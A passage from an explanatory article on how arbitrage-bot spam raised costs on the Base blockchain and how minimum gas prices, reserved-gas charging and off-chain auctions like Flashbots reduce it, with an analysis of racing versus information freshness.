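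### Who paid for the failed transactions

In November 2024, Base processed 15 million units of gas per second, of which 12 million were not spam. Over the next four months, the total rose by 11 million, while the non-spam portion stayed about the same. Bots therefore took nearly all the new capacity, though users may not have wanted it. Non-spam use began to grow again after February 2025.

According to Flashbots, users paid higher fees than they otherwise would have, although a transaction still cost only about a cent. Every computer that keeps a full copy of the ledger also had to run the failed transactions. Wang and colleagues report that several data services, including Etherscan, announced that they would end free API access to Base data because the network's high transaction volume was expensive to handle.

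### Prices and ordering rules

Base first tried reducing capacity, cutting its target for the gas in each block from 70 million to 50 million in June 2025. Wang and colleagues compared the 30 days before and after the cut, and found that spam from bots fell by 34 percent but other activity also fell, by 24 percent.

Base later introduced a minimum gas price and raised it in steps. Average daily spam fell by 28 percent between October 2025 and February 2026, though Wang and colleagues caution that other factors may have contributed. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure*, a summary of the same research, reports that other activity held steady or grew after the minimum price took effect. The minimum price affects bots more than users because bots pay it on hundreds of failed attempts, while a user pays it once per transaction.

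In early 2025, arbitrage bots used about 51 percent of gas on Base and 55 percent on Optimism, but only 7 percent on Arbitrum, according to *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*. Arbitrum already had a substantial minimum gas price, which may explain its lower share, though the networks also differ in other ways.

The newer blockchain Monad charges for all the gas a transaction reserves, even if it uses less. Speculative transactions often reserve a lot of gas but use little when they fail, so this rule raises the fees for failed transactions in particular.

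A network can also charge more for early places in a block. In Wang and colleagues' model, this reduces spam if many ordinary users also bid for those places. Category Labs notes that spam can increase slightly if no ordinary users bid, because bots gain more control over where their transactions land without paying extra.

On Ethereum, bots could see waiting transactions and competed by raising their own fees. Daian and colleagues described these public bidding wars in *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019) and called them priority gas auctions. When a bot lost, its transaction could still take up space in a block, and the bot could still pay a fee.

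Flashbots then built software that moved the bidding off the blockchain. Bots still bid money against each other, but losing bids no longer reached a block as failed transactions. According to a newsletter by JonahB, Maddiaa0 and NFTtaylor, miners with most of Ethereum's computing power were running the software by early 2021, which ended most of the public bidding wars.

Flashbots now proposes similar auctions for networks such as Base. Flashbots builds such systems, so it has an interest in the idea, but Ethereum's experience supports the proposal. Bots need to see waiting trades in order to bid, so Flashbots would run the bots inside secure hardware that prevents them from leaking or exploiting what they see. An auction also takes time, which limits how quickly a network can produce blocks.

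### Being first and being up to date

In both cases the bots compete to be first, which is different from keeping their information fresh. Suppose a bot checks a price at random moments and a server answers every check at once. The average age of the bot's information, in seconds, is one divided by its number of checks per second. But if a profit goes to whichever bot checks first after the price changes, a bot's chance of winning is its share of all the bots' checks.

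| Bot's checks per second | Rivals' checks per second, combined | Bot's chance of being first | Average age of its information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 second |
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 0.1 seconds |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 0.1 seconds |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 0.01 seconds |

A bot in a race has to keep up with its rivals, even when getting information a hundredth of a second sooner has no value in itself.

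Taking turns also works less well for arbitrage bots than for agents fetching a price. When ten agents take turns fetching a price, each turn resets the age of one agent's data, and the others keep the data they already have. If ten arbitrage bots take turns after a gap opens, the first takes the profit and the other nine turns are worthless. The bots could rotate who goes first, but the nine behind would have a reason to jump ahead each time.

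Extra capacity helps agents that want fresh information, because each can take its turn more often. A race still has only one winner, and extra capacity may only allow more attempts, as it did for a time on the Base blockchain.

An auction removes the incentive to send the most requests. A lottery would too, but it would again reward companies for using multiple identities. If every accredited registrar got one ticket for each expired name, DropCatch's registrars would hold almost half the tickets.
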